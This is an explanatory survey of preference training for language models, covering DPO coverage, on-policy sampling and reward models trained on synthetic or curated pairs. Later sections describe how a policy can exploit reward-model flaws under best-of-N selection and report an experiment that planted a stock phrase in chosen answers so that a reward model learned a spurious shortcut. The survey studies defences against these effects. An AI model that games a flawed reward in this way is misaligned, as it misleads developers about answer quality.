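A trained model will encounter prompts and write answers that its dataset doesn't contain. Coverage of answers is how far the data span what the trained model might write. Researchers often measure it by dividing the probability that the trained model writes each answer by the probability that the data source does, and taking the largest ratio. If the model gives some answer half the time and the source writes it once in a thousand, the ratio for that answer is 500. The smaller the largest ratio, the better the coverage, and the ratio is infinite if the source never writes an answer that the model gives. Coverage of prompts is how far the data span the prompts that the model might receive. A dataset of school mathematics, for example, contains little evidence about how to answer a customer's complaint.

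### What happens to an answer outside the data?

Suppose the pairs about keeping bread fresh compare reheating with refrigeration, and no answer mentions freezing, which works better than either. Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of such a missing answer. Their proof treats each answer's log-ratio, log[π(y)/ref(y)], as a variable that training can adjust independently. The freezing answer's log-ratio doesn't appear in the loss, so the update leaves it unchanged.

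DPO gets no direct evidence about answers missing from the pairs, but their probabilities still change. One reason is that probabilities add up to 1. If three answers start with a probability of a third each, and training raises the first one's score by a point, lowers the second's by a point and leaves the third's unchanged, the third answer's probability falls from 33% to 24%.

The other, more important reason is that training a neural network doesn't adjust each answer's probability separately, because the same parameters produce every answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* contains nearly the same theorem, but in its one-step test, mentioned earlier, an answer similar to the chosen one became more likely, while unrelated answers barely changed.

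The loss doesn't control this movement. The same paper proves that a model can minimise the DPO loss and still behave arbitrarily outside the data. Suppose the data contain only answers A and B, and the ideal odds of A to B are three to one. A model that gives A 75% and B 25% has the same loss as one that gives A 0.3%, B 0.1% and puts the other 99.6% on nonsense.

The movement can also be useful. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers described by two features, where the middle answer has half of each. For the bread question, the features could be how much an answer blames drying and how much it blames starch. If every pair has the mixed answer as preferred and the drying answer as rejected, training moves the model towards starch, and the probabilities change like this.

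| Answer | Role in the data | Start | After some training | After more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames drying | Rejected | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| Blames both equally | Chosen | 33% | 24% | 12% |
| Blames starch | Absent | 33% | 67% | 87% |

Both answers in the data become less likely, and the third, which is the best but absent from the data, becomes the most likely. Likelihood displacement is harmless here, even desirable. But if the three answers were short, medium and extremely long, the same process would train the model to write extremely long answers, much as DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two led to answers filled with headings. The extrapolation works only if the feature that separates chosen from rejected answers keeps tracking quality beyond the range of the data.

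### The theoretical case for fresh answers

Song and colleagues compare how much coverage different training methods need. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded scores, that the reference model wrote the answers in the data, and that the learned scores are accurate on average for such answers. DPO then needs global coverage, meaning that the coverage ratio stays below some limit C for every model that training could produce. This keeps the gap between the trained model and the best possible one at most proportional to C times the scores' root-mean-square error. A model trained without global coverage can fit the data almost perfectly and still perform arbitrarily badly.

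Their counterexample has a reference model that writes only two of three possible answers. In a simplified version, DPO underestimates the scores of both by 0.01. At β = 0.1, that lowers both probabilities by about 10%, and the lost probability goes to the third answer. Because the reference model never writes that answer, this small error makes the divergence from the reference model infinite.

The older method, a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, needs less coverage. It samples from the current model during training and penalises divergence from the reference model on those samples, so a model that started writing an answer missing from the pairs would be penalised. The coverage limit therefore has to hold only for models near the reference model.

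The contrast is less stark for real language models because they give every possible answer some probability. This makes C finite, but for long answers it can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. The limit for nearby models can also be very large. The result applies to reinforcement learning with a reward model, so it doesn't directly justify running DPO on pairs that the student wrote before training began.

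Song and colleagues tested the idea with HyPO, which adds a penalty to DPO for divergence, measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current model. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. The gain was smaller on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where HyPO scored 30.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 28.4. Fresh answers may therefore help partly by restraining the model on answers the preference data don't cover, which requires no new preferences.

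How much fresh answers help depends on where the good answers are. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using invented goals based on length so that they knew every answer's true score. They used reinforcement learning and varied how recently the current model had written its training answers.

Fresher samples gave better results when the goal was the shortest possible answer, which the reference model rarely wrote, but made almost no difference when the goal was an answer of about average length, which it wrote very often. Freshness mattered most when the researchers also cut 95% of the answers in the preference data to short random lengths, so that the data looked unlike the reference model's own output. Tests with a reward model of human preferences also favoured fresh samples, although the model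 in those tests had only 1.4 billion parameters.

This works because sampling and training are repeated. Suppose a model writes a certain kind of good answer once in a thousand attempts. Two samples for each of 10,000 prompts will include about 20 such answers. If training on those pairs raises the rate to one in a hundred, the next batch will include about 200.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this into a theorem about DPO. In each round, the current model writes two answers per prompt, a judge labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs, keeping the original reference model in the loss. They assume that the judge's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, that the model can represent the ideal solution, and that each batch is large enough.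 Under these assumptions, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

A learner trained only on answers from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² pairs to reach an error of ε, where C measures how poorly the starting model covers the target. An on-policy learner needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε), where R bounds how far away the target can be. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first learner needs a million pairs and the on-policy learner needs about 39,000.

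Both learners still need a first batch of about C pairs before they learn much. Fresh sampling makes good answers more common if the model already writes them occasionally, but it can't produce ones that the model practically never writes. The analysis also makes the strong assumption that the judge is perfect. Kim and colleagues note that with a biased judge, the model converges on the judge's preferences instead.

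Their limited experiments agree with the theory. On summarisation, five rounds of fresh pairs kept helping, while repeated passes over the first round's pairs stopped helping early and then did some harm. The same model wrote both sets, so this comparison isolates freshness unusually well. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 32.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and reached 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 after successive rounds, compared with 41.3 after three passes over fixed data. Most scores on knowledge and reasoning tests differed by about a point or less, and the model trained on fixed data scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA.

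### Mixing in the student's own answers

Replacing only a small part of an existing dataset takes less compute. Pan and colleagues did this for 10% or 20% of their UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. If this new answer beat the existing chosen answer, it became the chosen answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected answer. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores.

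| Existing chosen answers | No on-policy answers | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Poor | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

When the chosen answers were good, about 4,000 altered pairs added almost five points, and another 4,000 added nothing. The first 10% added 1.4 points on GSM8K, while TruthfulQA fell by 1.9. The gain for the poor dataset may be even smaller than it looks, because its baseline of 25.8 seems to come from a dataset with slightly worse chosen answers. The matching dataset scored 26.7.

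Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy answers increase the benefit of good data but can't make up for bad data. But their procedure changes the quality of the answers as well as who wrote them. It picks the best of eight, which can improve the chosen answer and often improves the rejected one too. Taking the best of eight answers from another model of similar strength would show how much of the five points comes from using the student's own answers.

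They stopped at 20% on-policy answers because earlier work had linked larger shares to unstable training. That can't be a general rule, because Kim and colleagues used only on-policy answers for three rounds and saw steady gains.

### Is on-policy data always better?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the best source of answers depends on the student model. They trained several models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's answers, which many models had written, or the student's own. PairRM, a small judge, labelled all the pairs. These are the trained models' scores on AlpacaEval 2.

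| First round, then second | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers, UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers, own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

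Llama-3 always gained more from its own answers. Phi-2 hardly learned from either kind. Zephyr's own answers helped it a great deal after a round of UltraFeedback but much less before it, and the order made an 11-point difference.

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model needs diverse answers to learn which answers the judge prefers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it needs high-quality answers. To separate the effect of diversity from that of who wrote the answers, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, whose answers were better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. In a first round of training, these pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own answers and far less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. In a second round, after UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback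 data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers.

The first result has another possible explanation besides diversity. UltraFeedback's answers come from models of very different strength, so its pairs probably have wider quality gaps and more reliable labels than pairs sampled from one model.

The proposed test for telling the stages apart uses PairRM to compare two of the student's answers to each prompt with two from the existing dataset. The developer then trains on whichever source wins more often. Llama-3's answers won 62% of the comparisons at the start. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2's won 23%. Across five models, including two small ones from the Qwen and Pythia families, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. The test takes little compute and is evidently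 useful, but it amounts to training on the better answers and doesn't measure diversity. Its result also depends on the dataset and the judge as well as on the student.

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples help most when the model rarely writes good answers. Phi-2 rarely writes good answers, yet its own samples helped it least. This may be because Tajwar and colleagues refreshed the samples throughout training, whereas Phi-2 got one large batch per round and had the alternative of learning from much stronger models. A single batch from a weak model may contain too few good answers for training to get started, as the theory of Kim and colleagues would predict.

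### Teacher's answers chosen, student's own rejected

In one common design, a teacher writes the chosen answers in advance and the student writes the rejected ones. The data then cover both the student's actual mistakes and good answers that it seldom writes.

If the student keeps writing new rejected answers as it trains, this is close to SFT on the teacher's answers, as the previous section explained. The full argument of Pan and colleagues goes as follows:

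1. DPO multiplies the push on each pair by a weight, σ(z), where z is the rejected answer's DPO score minus the chosen one's. For small z, this weight is about ½ + z/4.
2. The constant ½ gives a steady pull towards the chosen answers, which is the SFT update. Its push against the rejected answers averages to zero.
3. The z/4 part slightly changes the strength of the pull towards the chosen answers. It also leaves a pull back towards the reference model.

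The result is approximately

DPO update ≈ (β/2) × [SFT update + (β/2) × pull towards the reference model]

At β = 0.1, the second term has a weight of only 0.05. In the test on UltraFeedback prompts, SFT and this version of DPO scored within two points of each other on AlpacaEval 2 and within one point on four other benchmarks. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, DPO scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 18.7.

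The approximation holds only if z is small as well as β. If the chosen answer leads by one point, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximation gives 0.25. If it leads by two points, the true weight is 0.12 and the approximation gives 0. For larger leads, the approximate weight is negative.

More importantly, many developers sample the rejected answers once and never refresh them. The cancellation then fails as soon as the student changes, and DPO starts to extrapolate. In the three-answer example from the first section, the teacher writes answer 3 half the time. With refreshed rejections, the student would also write it about half the time, but with fixed rejections from the reference model and β = 0.5, the optimum is 77%.

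That may explain why, in the CLAIR experiments, DPO with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers preferred over Llama's made Llama worse, although SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers helped. Llama's answers stayed fixed for all 18 passes, so training was long enough to exaggerate every difference between the two models' answers.

### Which prompts?

Coverage theory treats the prompts as fixed and assumes that the trained model will be given similar ones. In practice, developers choose the mix, and adding prompts for a task they care about can make the model worse at it. When the Olmo 3 developers added more code prompts to their preference data, code scores fell. One possible reason is that they labelled the better code using a judge or a difference in model size, without running it, so the model may have learned more about style than correctness from the extra pairs.

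Adding more data of every kind can also stop helping. On some of Olmo 3's tasks, the gains peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Extra pairs usually mean extra updates, and DPO's optimum is so extreme that longer training can do harm whatever the prompts are. Holding the number of updates fixed while varying the number of different prompts would separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of longer training.

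The same problem affects the two prompt sets that Pan and colleagues used. Training on the best and worst answers to 4,603 Open Assistant prompts raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.2 points and lowered its IFEval score by 2.0. Training on the UltraFeedback pairs described earlier raised both scores. The UltraFeedback set had nine times as many prompts, but its chosen answers were also better, and the model received nine times as many updates.

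The reverse pairs of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, are clearer evidence that prompts matter. These pairs put failed answers under new prompts that the answers satisfied. Only the prompts were new, but this worked far better than duplicating ordinary pairs.

Machine-written prompts may leave out the cases in which the usual preference should flip. This happens if a model writes every question from the same list of topics, or if every request asks for a short answer. NVIDIA's synthetic prompts also appeared to be easier than real users' prompts, so they may leave out hard cases too. A direct test would compare machine-written prompts with users' prompts, using the same number of pairs and the same models to write and judge the answers.

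### What repeated rounds do to variety

Repeatedly training a model on pairs it wrote itself can narrow what it writes, and how much depends largely on the reference model. If a developer replaces the reference with the newly trained model after each round, the preferences compound, so K rounds at a given β with unchanged scores have the same optimum as one round at β/K.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, this happens quickly.

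| Rounds | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Chance that two samples match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 93% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 98% |

Two identical answers can't form a useful pair, so the process also uses up its supply of training data. If the developer keeps the original reference model in the loss, the optimum stays at the figures for one round.

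*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows the same effect in a simplified model. Each answer is a number, only one value is correct, and the reference model is replaced every round. If the answers start with a variance of 1 and β is 0.1, the variance falls to 0.048 after one round and 0.010 after five, while the average approaches the correct value. The paper treats this as successful convergence, which is fair when only one answer is right, but the lost variety would be a drawback for requests with many good answers, such as a poem or a list of names for a bakery.

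Kim and colleagues make the same argument about REBEL, a relative of DPO that fits differences in a reward model's scores and replaces the reference model each round. In their test, REBEL's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 40.8 to 43.8 over three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A modified version, which subtracts the preferences that the model has already learned, was still improving at 44.1. The drop is in the predicted direction but is less than a point. AlpacaEval 2 grades only one answer per prompt, so it can't measure a loss of variety directly. A developer could measure it by sampling ten answers to each of a fixed set of open-ended prompts after every round and counting how many are substantially different.

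## How well do reward models trained on synthetic pairs judge new answers?

A reward model can do well on a test set and still mislead the policy, the language model that learns from its scores. DPO uses preference pairs only during training. A reward model, however, must go on to score answers that appeared in no pair, and the policy is trained to produce answers that score highly, whether or not they are good.

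Simple selection already creates a lot of pressure. Suppose a reward model overrates any answer that opens with a certain stock phrase, and 5% of a policy's answers do. If the developer scores one answer per prompt, the flaw affects one prompt in twenty. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the phrase always wins, the chance that the kept answer contains it is

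1 − 0.95ᴺ

Suppose a reward model strongly favours a phrase that appears in 5% of a policy's answers. The chance that at least one of N independent samples contains the phrase is 34% for N = 8 and 96% for N = 64. When the highest-scoring sample is chosen, a flaw that barely lowers accuracy on random pairs can therefore determine nearly every output. Reinforcement learning also rewards the phrase, which makes it more common among the samples. The training pairs therefore have to resemble what the policy will write and keep the reward model from relying on features that only correlate with quality.

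### Labels from an existing reward model

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used one preference model to make training data for the next. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".

1. They trained a labelling model on half of a human-labelled dataset. It reads two answers together and picks one.
2. For each prompt in the other half, the SFT model wrote 64 answers.
3. The labelling model ran a tournament to find the best and worst of the 64, which became the chosen and rejected answers.
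4. They trained a new reward model, which scores one answer at a time, on equal parts human and synthetic pairs.

The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts, with 11-billion-parameter models. The last column shows how often a separate judge preferred the reward model's pick from 64 answers over an ordinary answer from the SFT model.

| Training data | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
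|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus ordinary self-labelled pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best over random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best over worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling every pair of samples did slight harm because many of the labels were wrong. Using only the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 samples fixed this, and the gains matched or exceeded those from adding the other half of the human data. But the labelling model scored 72.5% on human pairs, so the new reward model only matched it on this measure. The higher win rate is more impressive, and Pace and colleagues attribute it partly to the policy having written the synthetic answers, whereas other models had written many of the human-labelled ones.

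They also prove that the labels become reliable as N grows. If the labelling model's probability is within ε of the true one for every possible pair, the best answer beats the worst with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε, so an error of at most 0.1 guarantees at least 80%. But the proof assumes that this limit on the error holds for every pair, and the main danger is that picking extremes favours the answers that the labelling model misjudges most.

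Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers can make the labels more accurate but also tie them more closely to a shortcut such as length. Suppose the labelling model's score is an answer's true quality plus half its length, where quality and length vary independently and by the same amount. With two samples, the higher-scoring answer is the better one 85% of the time and the longer one 65% of the time. With 64 samples, the highest-scoring answer is almost always better than the lowest-scoring one, but it is also longer about 95% of the time. A new reward model could fit nearly all of those pairs by measuring length.

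Pace and colleagues found no sign of this problem with up to 64 samples. When they repeated the procedure, using each new reward model to label the next batch, accuracy on human-labelled pairs fell while the quality of the best-of-64 picks kept rising. They conclude that the reward models were getting better at judging the policy's own answers. That is plausible, but the judge that graded the picks was trained on human labels from the same dataset, so it could share a bias with the reward models and fail to detect it.

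### Is it the size or the curation?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used machine labels on a far larger scale, and people checked some of them. It gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources, many with labels from language models, and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and the developers used these to find the current reward model's mistakes. For each mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage, which involved no people, kept a pair if a reward model trained only on human-checked data agreed with the label, and either the first stage's reward model or the language models did too.

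The developers tested the recipe on an early version with 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models during the first stage.

| Training pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, with discarded pairs reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
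| The same, with discarded pairs reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding more data did little by itself. Training on another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage didn't improve the reward model beyond its starting point. In a separate test, a reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. With curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough to train a reward model that beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

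Reversing the discarded pairs added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, probably because the reversals were right more often with guidance. People agreed with 92% of the reversals when the two Skywork filters worked together, but with only 60%, not much better than chance, when two older reward models filtered the pairs.

In one experiment, the benefit of human guidance depended on what help the annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what to look for, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines, code execution and other language models. So most of the benefit came from careful checking with tools. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model with the same tools and instructions would do as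 well.

### The planted phrase

A reward model can learn a shortcut even from correctly labelled pairs, if some irrelevant feature appears more often in the better answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RRM* by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the chosen answers in a dataset of 700,000 pairs and training an ordinary reward model on the altered data. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and had the reward model pick the best.

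A sound reward model would pick answers with the phrase about as often as they occurred, but the ordinary one favoured them. By the formula from the section on fixed pairs, guessing from the phrase alone would identify the chosen answer only 55% of the time, because most pairs don't contain the phrase. But when one answer in a pair does contain it, that answer is always the chosen one, so training pushes a reward model to give the phrase a high score.

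The remedy, a robust reward model (RRM), is trained on extra pairs that include answers to other prompts. For each original pair, Liu and colleagues took both answers to each of two other prompts and labelled the new pairs by two rules. First, an answer written for the prompt beats any answer written for another prompt, which gives eight new pairs. Under the question about stale bread, for instance, even a poor answer about bread beats an excellent one about bicycle tyres. Second, two answers written for other prompts tie, which gives six more pairs, and the reward model should give each answer a 50% chance of winning.

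This puts the phrase in both chosen and rejected answers, at 5% of each in the eight new pairs with a winner. With the original pair included, when only one answer has the phrase, that answer is chosen 56% of the time instead of always. The real proportions differed because the team kept only new pairs on which the ordinary reward model was clearly wrong or unsure, but those pairs are the most likely to correct it.

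RRM picked the answer with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. But when both answers in a training pair are on topic, the phrase still appears only in the chosen one, so a reward model could learn to reward the phrase whenever the answer is on topic. Because policies nearly always write on-topic answers, this would be almost as harmful as rewarding the phrase everywhere.

Liu and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model on the data without the planted phrase. They then used each model to rank answers from Gemma-2-9B-it and made pairs for DPO from the rankings.

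| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, length-corrected | 33.5 | 52.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, uncorrected | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

Much of the improvement comes from shorter answers. ODIN, an earlier method that targets only length, reached 48.3 on the length-corrected test, and RRM gains only two points without the correction. The rise on Chat-Hard may also overstate the improvement from RRM, as it may have for *Self-Taught Evaluators*, because both methods train on answers to the wrong question and some Chat-Hard pairs include such answers.

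### Editing one quality at a time

A reward model can learn about relevance from answers to other prompts, but not about accuracy or clarity. To teach those qualities, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Like RMBoost, Crome has a language model rewrite an answer to make it better or worse, but each of Crome's edits targets a single quality.

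Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists the qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities, changing as little else as possible.

Such an edit can still bring unwanted changes with it. A clearer answer may also be longer, and a reward model could learn the length. Crome therefore takes the same two answers, places them under an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Neither helps someone who asked how to mend a tyre, so their difference in length shouldn't affect the score. For a tie, with d as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

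−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Nobody has to name the irrelevant features in advance. Like RRM's, though, the tie teaches the reward model to ignore length only when the answers are paired with the wrong question.

Srivastava and colleagues tried two more direct alternatives to the unrelated questions. One paraphrased an answer and labelled the two versions a tie. The other rewrote the rejected answer until its content matched the chosen one. The second did best on reWordBench, which checks whether rankings stay the same after changes such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text. The unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, so the team used them in the main version. These are its RewardBench scores for ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-it and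 trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mainly from safety, and Crome does slightly worse on both chat categories. Some of the lead may come from knowledge captured in Gemini, since Crome needs an editor model and RRM doesn't. For models that compare two answers directly, Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points with Gemini as the editor, but by only 2.6 with the weaker Gemma-3-27B.

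In best-of-N tests on RewardBench's prompts, GPT-4 compared the answers that different reward models had picked. With four samples, Crome's pick beat the ordinary model's in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. With 32 samples, it won 45% and lost 22%. The margin grew as ties became less common. Crome won 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties with either number of samples, so its advantage did not grow under heavier selection.

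### Reweighting the pairs and checking the prompt

Two methods from 2026 use edits or extra signals without making new preference pairs. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to strip surface features, such as formatting or stock phrases, from the chosen answer, and checks during training how much the reward model's preference depends on them. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 points above the rejected one with its formatting and 1.7 points above without it, the change is 0.3 and the pair gets a weight of 0.7 instead of 1. A larger change lowers the weight further, to a minimum of 0.1, and an extra penalty applies if the rejected answer then scores higher.

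DynaCF's clearest gains came on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. It raised the score from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Random guessing would score 50%, so an ordinary reward model can do worse than chance on these comparisons, and DynaCF brought the smaller model up to chance. Calculating the weights once before training lowered the score to 38.5%, presumably because an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 86.5% on the same test, so better data can raise the score far more than reweighting did here.

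Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the question was. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. Each prompt has four answers from different sources, so the decoder learns what the answers share and ignores individual habits such as padding. The error in the reconstruction then enters the reward model's loss. In a fully trained model, the effect is

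new score = ordinary score − k × reconstruction error

where k sets the strength of the penalty. On RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.22% to 86.83%. That average counts every test pair equally, and if each of the four categories counts equally instead, the rise is from 83.1% to 85.4%. RRM, which the team retrained on the same data, reached 85.9% by the first measure. Accuracy on safety fell by 1.5 points, because a refusal reveals little about the question and so looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues switch the penalty off for the most extreme pairs, which only partly solves the problem.

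### Pairs without any text

Writing and labelling answers takes most of the time in these methods. LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), skips both steps by generating new pairs as numbers instead of text.

LENS represents each answer by an embedding, the long list of numbers that makes up a language model's final internal state after it reads the prompt and answer. It trains a small network to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and expand it again, while keeping chosen and rejected answers apart. To make a new pair, it adds a little random noise to the compressed versions of a chosen and a rejected answer, expands both, and keeps the original label. A second small network is trained on the original and new pairs to score embeddings.

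Tao and colleagues expanded a set of 1,000 pairs eightfold. Generation took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for a method that writes answers as text, so they claim an 18-fold speed-up. The whole process took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2, which is 13 times faster. They also describe the generator as 16,000 times smaller, with half a million parameters against 8 billion, but LENS still needs the 8-billion-parameter model to produce the embeddings.

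Reward models trained on LENS's synthetic pairs picked better answers from 16 samples. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average quality score of the picks rose from 1.43 to 2.20, compared with a rise from 1.49 to 1.93 for the best text-based method. A reward model from Skywork assigned these scores, so they may partly measure agreement between reward models. In a separate test, GPT-4 preferred a model fine-tuned on LENS's picks to one fine-tuned on the text-based method's picks in 61% of comparisons.

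LENS produces pairs of embeddings, which a developer can't read. Reading a hundred text pairs can reveal that every rejected answer breaks off halfway, or that an edit has corrected a mistake instead of introducing one. With embeddings, there is no obvious way for a person or a checker to tell whether the label is right, and comparing a new embedding with those of real answers would give only a rough idea. The pairs also can't be used for DPO, which needs the probabilities of actual words, and they don't transfer to a model with different embeddings.

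Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the noise can shrink the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. But they measure that gap with the best score their network could learn from the original kind of data. If length predicts the label in the original pairs, the new pairs will preserve the length difference as well as any difference in quality. If one of the 1,000 original pairs is labelled wrongly, its noisy copies will be too.

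### What benchmark scores show

Most of these results are RewardBench scores, which have become hard to interpret. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that as reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on seven newer benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress came from models built in similar ways.

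The same method can give different results in different studies. The RRM, Crome and causal decomposition studies each applied RRM to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and each found a higher RewardBench average than with ordinary training, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. However, the results for individual categories conflicted. In the original study, RRM gained five points on safety and lost four on reasoning. When Lu and colleagues adapted it to a Bradley-Terry model, it lost almost nine points on safety and gained more than eight on reasoning.

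RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is harder than the original RewardBench. A reward model has to pick the best of several answers, some of them very similar, instead of the better of two. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on the subject, and ties between equally good answers. Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.1 on RewardBench and 71.8 on RewardBench 2. On following exact instructions, the earlier Skywork models scored about 40, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 66.

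In both benchmarks, one answer counts as best for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adapts to what each user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a separate prompt to suit each answer. For example, the terse, formal answer suits a lawyer who wants a precise definition of armed robbery, and the chatty one suits someone who wants a talk for teenagers. Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model can't succeed by always preferring the same style.

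The best of 24 reward models chose the right answer from a pair 70% of the time and from all four answers 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Zhou and Li warn that accuracy on pairs may not carry over to picking the best of several answers, but the eleven models they compare most fully rank in the same order on both measures.

RMGAP ranks some reward models differently from older benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 6.5 points more than the Qwen version of the same size across seven benchmarks, but scores two points lower on pairs in RMGAP. The RMGAP results also support keeping a separate reward model, since Tülu 3's reward model scored 63% on pairs, while the reward implicit in the Tülu 3 model trained with DPO scored 55%.

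None of this shows that a higher score leads to a better policy. The most direct evidence comes from Skywork's developers, who used four of their reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the resulting policies' average scores on four tests.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
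| None (SFT only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier version, 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| V2, 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Earlier version, 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

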